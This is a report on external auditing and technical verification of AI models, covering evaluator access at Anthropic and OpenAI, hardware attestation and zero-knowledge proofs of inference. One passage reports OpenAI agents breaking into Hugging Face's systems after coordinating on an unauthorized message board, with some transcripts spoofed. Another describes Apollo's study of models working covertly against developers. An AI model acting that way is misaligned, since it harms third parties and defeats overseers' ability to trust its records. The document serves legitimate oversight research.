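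The paper, published in January 2026, described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the baseline for frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It gave rough cost estimates, "with very high uncertainty": an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. It suggested that AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if investment began soon.

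These sums are small for a company that spends billions on computing. Confidentiality and a shortage of qualified auditors are probably larger obstacles. The levels are only a proposal, and if an evaluator claimed to have worked at AAL-2, somebody would have to check that claim too.

### Procedure, results and risk

An auditor can attest to very different claims: that a developer followed its own procedure, that a test gave a certain result, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective July 8), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, covers procedure and risk in separate clauses.

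About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it kept to the main procedural commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For example, Anthropic must collect internal criticism of each Risk Report, its regular account of how dangerous its models are, and send that criticism to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before they approve the report. A reviewer could confirm from the records that this happened even if the company ignored good criticism and reached the wrong conclusion.

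A statement about results attests to more because the evaluator has tested the model itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says outside assessments can confirm, or add evidence for, claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. When a developer describes a model as "the one the outside evaluator tested", the evaluator's report of a result supports only the event claim. A developer that shortens the report to "it passed" may be attributing to the evaluator a conclusion the evaluator never drew.

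Under the policy's external review clause, the reviewer receives an almost unredacted Risk Report and assesses whether it contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. The reviewer also considers where it disagrees with the report and how Anthropic could reduce the risk, and judges whether the public version's redactions are reasonable and whether they hide anything relevant to a disagreement. Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days. The reviewer must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what it likes, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

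The independence rules bar the reviewing organization from having a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review, and everyone above them in their organization, may not have a financial interest in the company or a family member, partner or housemate there. Anthropic should also avoid teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on work with AI companies. Anthropic selects the reviewer, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can elect some of the company's directors, must approve the choice.

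The duty to hold a review is narrower and applies only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its officers, board or trust decide whether the redactions are significant. The trust can also request a review at any time. The reviewer cannot block a release, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

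METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments before this version of the policy existed, and its reviews show how hard it is to vouch for a judgment about risk. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of the February 2026 Risk Report. METR tried to mark each point where the review's conclusions drew on non-public evidence, which included Anthropic's internal tests and a survey of how Anthropic staff used models. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out of the report, so the review does not endorse those omissions.

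METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access and had a different limit. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what the missing evidence concerns, which is more than most disclosures tell them, but they cannot check METR's reasoning from the evidence. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so on those points readers are trusting its judgment as well as its honesty.

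### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, outside evaluators began working on developers' premises. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face after coordinating on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

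noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the investigators took no payment. It also reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. An examiner may therefore have to check whether an AI system has falsified the records, as well as whether the company has. Six days is also short for this kind of work. According to The Decoder, METR itself had estimated that a full investigation, including whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

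On September 12, Anthropic committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes the terms. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture stayed off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing what they cover.

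Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and don't need approval, though Anthropic can still redact. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, started in the lowest tier. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Customers therefore need to know whether an "independent evaluator" can publish criticism without the company's permission.

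METR's position looks stronger than AAL-1, which relies heavily on what the company says. It falls short of AAL-3, which would give the auditor authority to examine any system or decision. The ban on architecture details could matter because a model's design may affect how easily people can monitor its reasoning.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three accused OpenAI of using pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers.

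Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In posts collected in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired over how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

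OpenAI says that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal account, reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of them had set messages with that person to disappear. According to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the AI blogger thezvi, OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm.

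Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but also with ordinary caution among people discussing their employer. OpenAI says it agrees with the researchers' recommendations and remains committed to outside evaluation.

Whoever is right, the case matters for attestation because an evaluator depends on employees to explain the records and point out what is missing. Staff who fear being fired for saying too much will say less, and the evaluator may never learn what they left out. If the researchers did break the rules, clearer rules might have prevented it. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR by default, except in listed categories. METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, in a list of proposals published the day before Anthropic's announcement.

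### OpenAI's agreements in November

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them "deep access" and linked the work to a White House accord on AI that it had signed in September. The assignments differ considerably:

- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred inside OpenAI and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
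- METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions the developer did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

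thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements break Altman's September pledge. The engagements are short, evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. The three dismissed researchers likewise regard the announcement as a retreat. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it could still widen them, but the access it has granted so far does not match what an employee has.

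Limited access can still support a useful attestation if the question is precise. Apollo's four questions make it fairly clear what its reports will and won't cover. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect what readers can judge.

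Apollo's rule on interviews is more troubling. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistake published as fact. But when only employees have the information, Apollo can't publish it without OpenAI's confirmation, so readers are again relying on the company's own statement.

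### When the law requires an audit

Every arrangement described so far depends on the developer's consent. A legal duty to have an audit would remove the option of declining one. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which followed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used third-party evaluators, and a developer can comply by reporting that it used none.

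Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. As introduced, AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and given people a way to report misconduct. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and its first version gave developers of certified systems a defence against some injury lawsuits. Such a defence would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. In Illinois, SB 315 takes the more direct approach of requiring audits.

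*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes a nonprofit that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that the United States set up after Enron to oversee accounting firms. Such a body could repeat a sample of audits and compare the results, much as the researchers in Gujarat rechecked pollution readings. The law already required Gujarat's plants to have audits when the experiment began, but many of the reports were false because the plants chose and paid their auditors.

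## What a hardware attestation shows

In computer engineering, "remote attestation" means that a machine reports which software it has loaded and signs the report with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. Unlike an auditor's signed opinion, the report involves no human review of the software. An auditor might notice that a safety test was too easy, whereas a chip only computes hashes and signs them. But a chip can do this for every customer, and even for every answer, which no auditor could.

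Besides the verifier and the relying party, *RFC 9334* names three roles. The attester is the machine that reports on itself. The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the machine can measure and sign reliably. The reference value provider, typically the software maker, supplies the hashes that the verifier expects in an acceptable report.

Suppose a hospital wants a hosted model to summarise patient notes. The developer's server is the attester, the chipmaker is the endorser and the hospital is the relying party. The hospital can run the verifier's software itself or have a security firm run it. The developer is usually also the reference value provider, so it supplies both the server and the standard for judging it.

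### Measuring, signing and checking

The server runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave. A remote attestation then takes four steps:

1. The processor measures the software, which means that it hashes the program as it loads it. In larger systems each program hashes the next one before starting it, and no program can alter the record about itself.
2. The hospital sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The processor puts the nonce and the measurement into a report and signs it.
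3. The verifier checks the signature against a chain of certificates that leads back to the manufacturer. It also checks that the nonce is the one the hospital just sent. Without a nonce, the server could replay a report from last month, when it was running other software.
4. The verifier compares the measurement with the published reference value.

These checks help little if the hospital sends its notes to a different machine. To guard against this, the enclave generates a key pair and puts the public key in the signed report. The hospital encrypts the notes with that key, so only the enclave that produced the report can read them.

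Model weights are large and often enter the enclave after the measured program has started, so the processor's own measurement does not cover them. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a workaround in which the program inside the enclave hashes the weights once at startup, has the hash signed and reuses it for every answer. The chip's signature identifies the program, but the customer has to trust that the program hashed the weights it actually uses.

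Large models also need a graphics processor (GPU), which must produce its own report. In *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan points out that the verifier must establish both that the GPU is trustworthy and that the main processor used it.

### What follows from a valid report

If every check succeeds, the hospital knows only that a genuine chip of a certain type loaded software with a certain hash, and that this software is at the other end of the connection.

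Attested code may still be harmful. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) states that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". If a program has a backdoor, the chip signs its hash as it would any other program's.

The reference value may also be one that nobody outside the company has checked. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always yields the same file, anyone can compute the hash and compare it with the reference value. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) observes that when the software is closed and the developer supplies the hash, the verifier learns only that "something with this digest" is running, and must trust the developer for the rest. According to *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026), Apple publishes some of the security-critical source code for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests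 on its own servers, but users still have to trust Apple's internal checks of the remainder.

A measurement at launch also does not cover what happens afterwards. Imamura explains that cloud machines need a separate, protected log of the files they open later, and that the verifier has to judge each entry.

Finally, a report covers only one machine. A developer could run the approved software on one server for inspectors and cheaper software on a thousand others, and every report from the first server would be genuine. A customer therefore needs a report for her own session, because one that a journalist obtained last week doesn't show what software she is using.

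### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used remote attestation for the safety test itself and then for the answers that customers receive. They started from an awkward situation. The provider will not share its weights, the auditor will not share its questions (a provider could use them to cheat), and the only available computer belongs to a third party that neither of them trusts. They set six goals:

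- Model verifiability (G1): the signed report includes hashes of the weights and the code.
- Audit verifiability (G2): the report ties the result to an approved version of the test.
- Confidentiality (G3): the weights and the test data stay secret.
- Transparency (G4): the hashes of the base software, the model and the test are public, and outsiders can verify how the base software was built.
- Statelessness (G5): nothing from one user's session survives into the next.
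- Output verifiability (G6): a user can check that an answer came from the audited model.

The design's threat model includes two adversaries. One controls the network and can intercept, alter or forge messages, though attacks that only block the service are out of scope. The other has physical or privileged access to the machine and can, for example, copy its memory or return it to an earlier state.

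In an optional first step, an enclave makes a quantized copy of the provider's model, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. The enclave then signs a record that links the hash of the copy to the hash of the original.

In the second step, the provider and the auditor each check the report of a fresh enclave before sending it anything. The provider uploads encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which stops either party's code from interfering with the measurements, and publishes the score and a signed record in a public log. (In the paper's pseudocode the signed data contain the hashes of the model and the test but not the score, although the text says that the record binds all three. A working system would have to sign the score too, or somebody could publish a different one next to a valid record.)

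In the third step, a new enclave fetches the audit record from the log and loads the provider's model. If the model's hash does not match the audit record, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise, it answers the customer's prompt and signs a record that links the weights, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that runs Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same tests on ordinary processors and on a GPU. Costs are per 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

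| Setup | Cost | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy | Toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit copy | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores, 4-bit copy | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores, 4-bit copy | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the ordinary four-core processor and, by the paper's own prices, about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's summary gives the second figure as 21.7, which is the ratio for the ordinary processor. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 500-token answer would take four and a half minutes.

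Most of this overhead came from running without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expected a protected GPU to reduce it to a factor of perhaps five. In 2026 Asokan reported that attesting an evaluation of models such as Llama-3.1-8B added between 0.12% and 10.11% to the running time on a system that combines Intel's trusted execution technology with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The overhead was highest when the test data stayed on a disk outside the enclave, because the system then had to hash each record as it read it, in case someone had swapped the data after the check. These percentages cover only measuring and signing, so they can't be compared directly with the factor of 48. They do suggest that overhead is no longer a good reason to refuse an attested test of a small model. There is less evidence for the largest models, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the protected mode could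 not yet spread a model over several GPUs.

The design still requires everyone to trust the hardware vendor, which for the prototype is Amazon. Imamura adds that Nitro Enclaves depend on the hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among customers, so Amazon's software has to be sound as well. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several vendors' hardware and letting each relying party choose which to trust. That makes a false result harder to pass off, but it puts the secret weights and questions at greater risk, since one broken enclave is enough to leak them. The experiments measured speed, cost and test scores. They did not test the claim that the design withstands a physical attacker, which rests on an argument about encrypted memory.

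### From the tested model to the one that answers

A system like this would give the customer evidence for most of the sentence "The model answering you is the one the outside evaluator tested, and it passed." The signed record with her answer contains a hash of the weights that produced it, and the audit record in the public log contains a hash of the weights that were tested. If the two match, the identity claim holds for that answer, provided the trust assumptions about the hardware and the enclave's software are correct. The log also supports the event claim, because it shows that a particular test ran on those weights and gave a particular score.

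The design also addresses one concern about selective publication, that a provider might report only its best run. The auditor must upload its questions to a fresh enclave for each audit, so it should know how many times the test ran and can object if the provider leaves out the other runs.

However, the optional first step weakens the identity claim, because a provider can have the quantized copy audited and then serve the full model. The signed record proves that the copy was made from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. If the pass mark is 475 refusals out of 500 harmful requests, the copy might pass with 480 while the full model fails with 470. In the prototype's tests, the two versions differed by about one toxic reply in 500 but by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU, though the setups differed in more than precision. Where a protected GPU makes it possible, the auditor should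 test the version that customers get.

The record Schnabl and colleagues describe also has no separate entry for a system prompt, so a provider might serve the audited weights with instructions the auditor never saw. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* includes the system prompt in its attestation, which seems the better choice.

A hardware attestation does not show whether the model has the property the test is meant to measure. The enclave runs whatever test the auditor loads, and the signature is just as valid for a bad test. For example, the prototype's paper counts MMLU among its safety benchmarks, but a high MMLU score mostly shows that a model knows the answers to exam questions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* says of its own scheme that remote attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

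### A language model as code reviewer

For closed software, the customer still gets a hash that only the developer can explain. Several papers from 2026 propose having a language model review the private code inside an enclave, which would then tie the model's verdict to the code's hash.

Breckenridge and colleagues give the example of Alice, a merchant who wants to know whether Bob's bill-payment service deletes card numbers after use. Bob submits his source code to an enclave, where a language model reads it under a published prompt. The enclave signs a record of the model's finding and the hash of the code, and never releases the code. When Alice connects to Bob's service, the service's own attestation gives the hash of the code it is running, and she accepts the finding only if the two hashes match. One review can serve all of Bob's customers. In a demonstration on a toy web server, the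 model found an access key left in the code and a flaw that exposed the database to attack.

Matching the hashes can take an extra step, because a server often runs a program built from the source code, and the built program has a different hash. Imamura uses a second enclave to build the program and sign a record of both hashes, so the verifier can trace the running program to its source, and the source to the verdict. Imamura's prototype used Bandit, a conventional scanner for Python code, but the design allows other reviewers, including a language model. The design also works for other private files, such as model weights.

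*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) lets the reviewer use tools to explore a whole code repository, and records the exchange in a hash chain so that nobody can later deny having given an answer. The most demanding reviews still rely on a frontier model outside the enclave, which the paper describes as a large compromise.

In each case, the signature shows that a known reviewer produced this verdict on this code. The verdict's accuracy depends on the reviewer's skill and on whether it can still find a fault that the developer has tried to hide. If the model and the prompt are public, Bob can run his own copy as often as he likes and rewrite the code until the review comes back clean. Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on the language model could leave flaws unreported or leak details of the code, and leave the study of such attacks on code reviews to future work. *Crypto x AI, AI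 x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that shares several authors with *πCreds*, lists the reviewer's reliability against code written to pass its review as an open research question.

Until someone answers that question, a clean review is best read like an auditor's limited assurance. Bob may also have commissioned ten reviews and shown Alice only one. Imamura recommends that relying parties specify the review they require, so that developers cannot choose the most favorable one.

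### Attested inference on the market

Breckenridge and colleagues write that many companies now sell language-model inference in hardware-isolated environments, and that many workloads run with minimal slowdown. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Microsoft's Azure offers an endpoint whose publicly verifiable policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. Anthropic has also published a technical approach to confidential inference.

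These products mainly aim to keep a customer's prompts secret from the model provider and a provider's weights secret from the cloud operator. A hospital can buy such a service, confirm that nobody can read its patients' notes, and still not know whether any outsider tested the model. It could find out only if the evaluator published the hash of the weights it tested and the service included the same hash in its reports. The hardware permits this check, but none of the companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offered it.

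The party that signs the report can also differ from the one the customer expects. Breckenridge and colleagues ran their prototype on Google's cloud, where Google issues a signed statement in place of the raw report from Intel's chip, so a customer who thought she was trusting Intel is actually trusting Google.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use, and judged that fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already has in production. The ratings measure whether the technology exists, so a mechanism can get the top rating even if it is easy to cheat. Ansari judged that the mechanisms are ready only if the company serving the model cooperates, and that none is adequate against a state-level actor serving the model. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them,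 agreeing exactly on five and rating the other two one step more conservatively.

### When the claimant owns the machine

The main objection to remote attestation is that published physical attacks have defeated current products, so a false report can pass every check. Chip vendors reply that their threat model, the list of attackers and abilities they claim to protect against, excludes physical access.

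This is a fair answer for a hospital that rents a server. The hospital worries about intruders, other tenants and software that the cloud company controls, and the enclave protects against these. The cloud company's staff could open the machine, but a reputable company would be risking a lot for the little it could gain from patients' notes. Breckenridge and colleagues make the same assumption when they place their enclave in such a company's data centre.

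When a developer makes a claim about its own model, the customer wants evidence that the developer is not secretly serving a cheaper one, so the developer is the adversary. If the developer owns the servers, it has full physical access to them, and a threat model that excludes physical attacks leaves out attacks the developer could carry out. *RFC 9334*, from the RFC Editor, notes more generally that possession of a device enables a number of attacks, so a verifier may trust machines on its own premises and distrust those that others own.

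Remote attestation is still useful in that situation, because much of what goes wrong is accidental. Schnabl and colleagues note that their system would catch a provider that mixed up audit results or deployed the wrong version by mistake. Attestation also makes lying harder to excuse. Swapping one model for another may take only a small configuration change, which a company can later call an oversight, but forging a hardware report requires a deliberate attack by someone on the staff.

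If the developer might go that far, somebody else has to control the building. The developer could rent servers from a cloud company with no stake in the claim, although several of the largest cloud companies also develop AI models. If Google attested to one of its own models on the service that Breckenridge and colleagues used, it would make the claim, own the machine and sign the report. A verifier can also trust only particular machines, by storing the keys of individual devices instead of accepting every chip that the manufacturer endorses. Inspectors could then list the servers they have examined and return unannounced. Failing that, the developer would need a cryptographic proof, which does not depend on the chip but takes far more computing to produce.

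How long a record must remain trustworthy also matters. To keep a patient's notes private, the chip has to stay secure while the notes are inside it, but customers may rely on an audit record in a public log for years. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that a credential issued by a compromised enclave remains valid, however short the compromise was. They want verifiers to reject reports from outdated platforms, which protects future checks but does not reveal which older records were false.

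## Cryptographic proof that a computation was done as stated

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check a computation even if the developer owns the data center and could tamper with every chip in it. The prover, the company running the model, sends its answer with some extra data. The verifier, usually the customer's own software, runs a comparatively short calculation on that data and accepts or rejects the answer.

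Cryptographers describe such systems by three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and the prover follows the procedure, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier accepts only with a stated, very small probability, whatever the prover does.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true.

A useful proof system must be both complete and sound, since a verifier could be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything. Zero knowledge is optional, but a developer with secret weights will insist on it. Short proofs can still leak secrets, and Allen and colleagues warn that people in the cryptocurrency industry often use "ZK" for proofs that are merely short.

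### Catching a wrong matrix product

Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying matrices. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check a matrix product. Suppose a server returns C as the product of two n-by-n matrices, A and B. Redoing the multiplication by the usual method would take about n³ steps. Instead, the verifier picks a vector r of n random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes only about 3n² steps, because it requires just three multiplications of a matrix by a vector.

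The two results always agree if C is right, and agree with probability at most 1/2 if it is wrong. When C is wrong, the difference D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The i-th entry of Dr is d times r_j, plus terms that do not involve r_j. Whatever those terms add up to, r_j = 0 and r_j = 1 give different totals, so at most one of them gives zero. Since r_j is a coin flip, the two results differ at least half the time.

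For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the server returns 51 in place of 50. There are four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

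Repeating the check with fresh vectors multiplies the probabilities, so a wrong product passes all 20 rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about a billion multiplications, against 69 billion for recomputing the product.

The verifier has to choose r after the server has fixed C. If the server had r = (1, 0) in advance, it could put any error in the second column of C and still pass the check.

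Proof systems for language models make each round more likely to catch a wrong result by drawing random numbers from a huge range instead of just 0 and 1. They also have to work without a live exchange, because a customer may want to check a proof months later. In the usual solution, the Fiat–Shamir method, the prover computes each "random" challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far. The prover still can't know the challenge before fixing its message, but it can retry in private, changing some detail each time until it gets a challenge that lets a false proof pass. Against 20 rounds of Freivalds' check, a cheating prover would need about a million tries, which is little work for a computer. The chance of error therefore has to be far smaller. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a bound of 2⁻¹⁰³ for a system that proves what a language model computed. Part of that margin comes from making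 the prover solve a puzzle that takes substantial computation for each attempt.

### From secret weights to a checked answer

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to have all three matrices, but the customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights. A zero-knowledge proof of inference avoids this problem in four steps.

1. The provider publishes a hash commitment to the weights. It usually builds this as a tree of hashes, so that it can later tie particular values to the fixed file without releasing the file.
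2. The provider rewrites the network as arithmetic constraints, which are equations between whole numbers modulo a prime. A matrix product becomes a set of multiplications and additions. For functions that are awkward to write this way, such as the softmax that turns scores into probabilities, the provider lists the permitted pairs of inputs and outputs in a table.
3. The provider runs the model on the customer's prompt, records every intermediate value, and proves that these values satisfy all the equations and that every table lookup was a permitted one.
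4. The customer's software checks the proof against the hash commitment, her prompt and the answer.

The third step often relies on the sumcheck protocol. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the protocol reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, each with a random challenge. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. At the end the verifier needs only a few values at randomly chosen points, which the provider links to the hash commitment.

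Mistakes in the second step can make the proof system unsound. Arithmetic modulo a prime wraps around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, 3 + 5 equals 1, so an equation meant to hold only for a total of 1 also holds for a total of 8. A dishonest provider could use this to change the model's computation and still pass verification. Solberg limits the values so that no equation can wrap, then tests the limits with forged proofs. The verifier rejected all of them, but two would have passed under slightly looser rules.

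The third step takes the most computing resources because the proof has to account for every intermediate value. For a text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters, Solberg counts about 600 billion values and 700 billion table lookups, too many to hold in memory at once. The numbers used in the proof are also poorly suited to AI chips, which are built for fast, low-precision arithmetic.

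### What the systems of 2025 and 2026 can prove

In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. A model needs one pass for each token it generates, so proving each pass separately is impractical for a long answer. *TOPLOC* (2025), which proposes a check that needs less computation, estimated that a proof of a 2,000-token answer could take 23 days to produce and 18 days to verify. Newer systems prove the whole sequence at once.

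Progress since then has been quick. In 2025, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presented a system that takes about 22 seconds to prove a computation by GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* still described proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters as computationally prohibitive. By November, Solberg had proved a computation by a 32-billion-parameter model on one GPU, and Anthropic had released FlashProve, a research prototype tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

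| System | Largest model | Tokens per second, one GPU | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB | Company says so |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 110 | 19 MB | Yes |

These figures come from the developers of each system, who used different hardware, input lengths and security levels, so the table can't show which system is fastest. Sable's proof size is for a text of 4,096 tokens, and FlashProve's is for a text of 1,024 tokens.

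Generating a proof still takes much more computation than running the model. According to Solberg, a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives an overhead of 72 to 94 times for FlashProve, measured against a setup with eight GPUs. Checking a proof takes much less computation. One processor core can check a FlashProve proof in about 21 seconds, or Solberg's 4,096-token proof in 19.

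Solberg's proofs are large. They also reveal some information, and about 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct the weights, so Solberg recommends the system for auditors of models whose weights are already public. Recursion, in which a second, smaller proof shows that a verifier accepted the first, could reduce the size. Wang's *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) builds a framework on this idea, and Solberg has built part of what it would need. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a network separately so that many machines can share the work. It reports proofs of about 6.9 KB per layer, but only for layers up to the width of the smallest GPT-2.

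### The model inside the proof

Both Solberg and Anthropic prove computations done by an approximation of the original model. Commercial models usually compute with floating-point numbers, which round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 1 rounds to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1. GPUs may change the order from one run to the next, and a tiny difference can change a token and everything after it. A proof needs a computation with exactly one right answer, so both systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic with fixed rounding.

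The conversion changes what the model writes. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5 agrees with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, though converted versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. FlashProve's version disagrees with the original at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. These small differences add up over an answer. If two versions agree on 93% of tokens and the disagreements are independent, they will agree on all of a 50-token answer only about 3% of the time. Unsurprisingly, Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every position.

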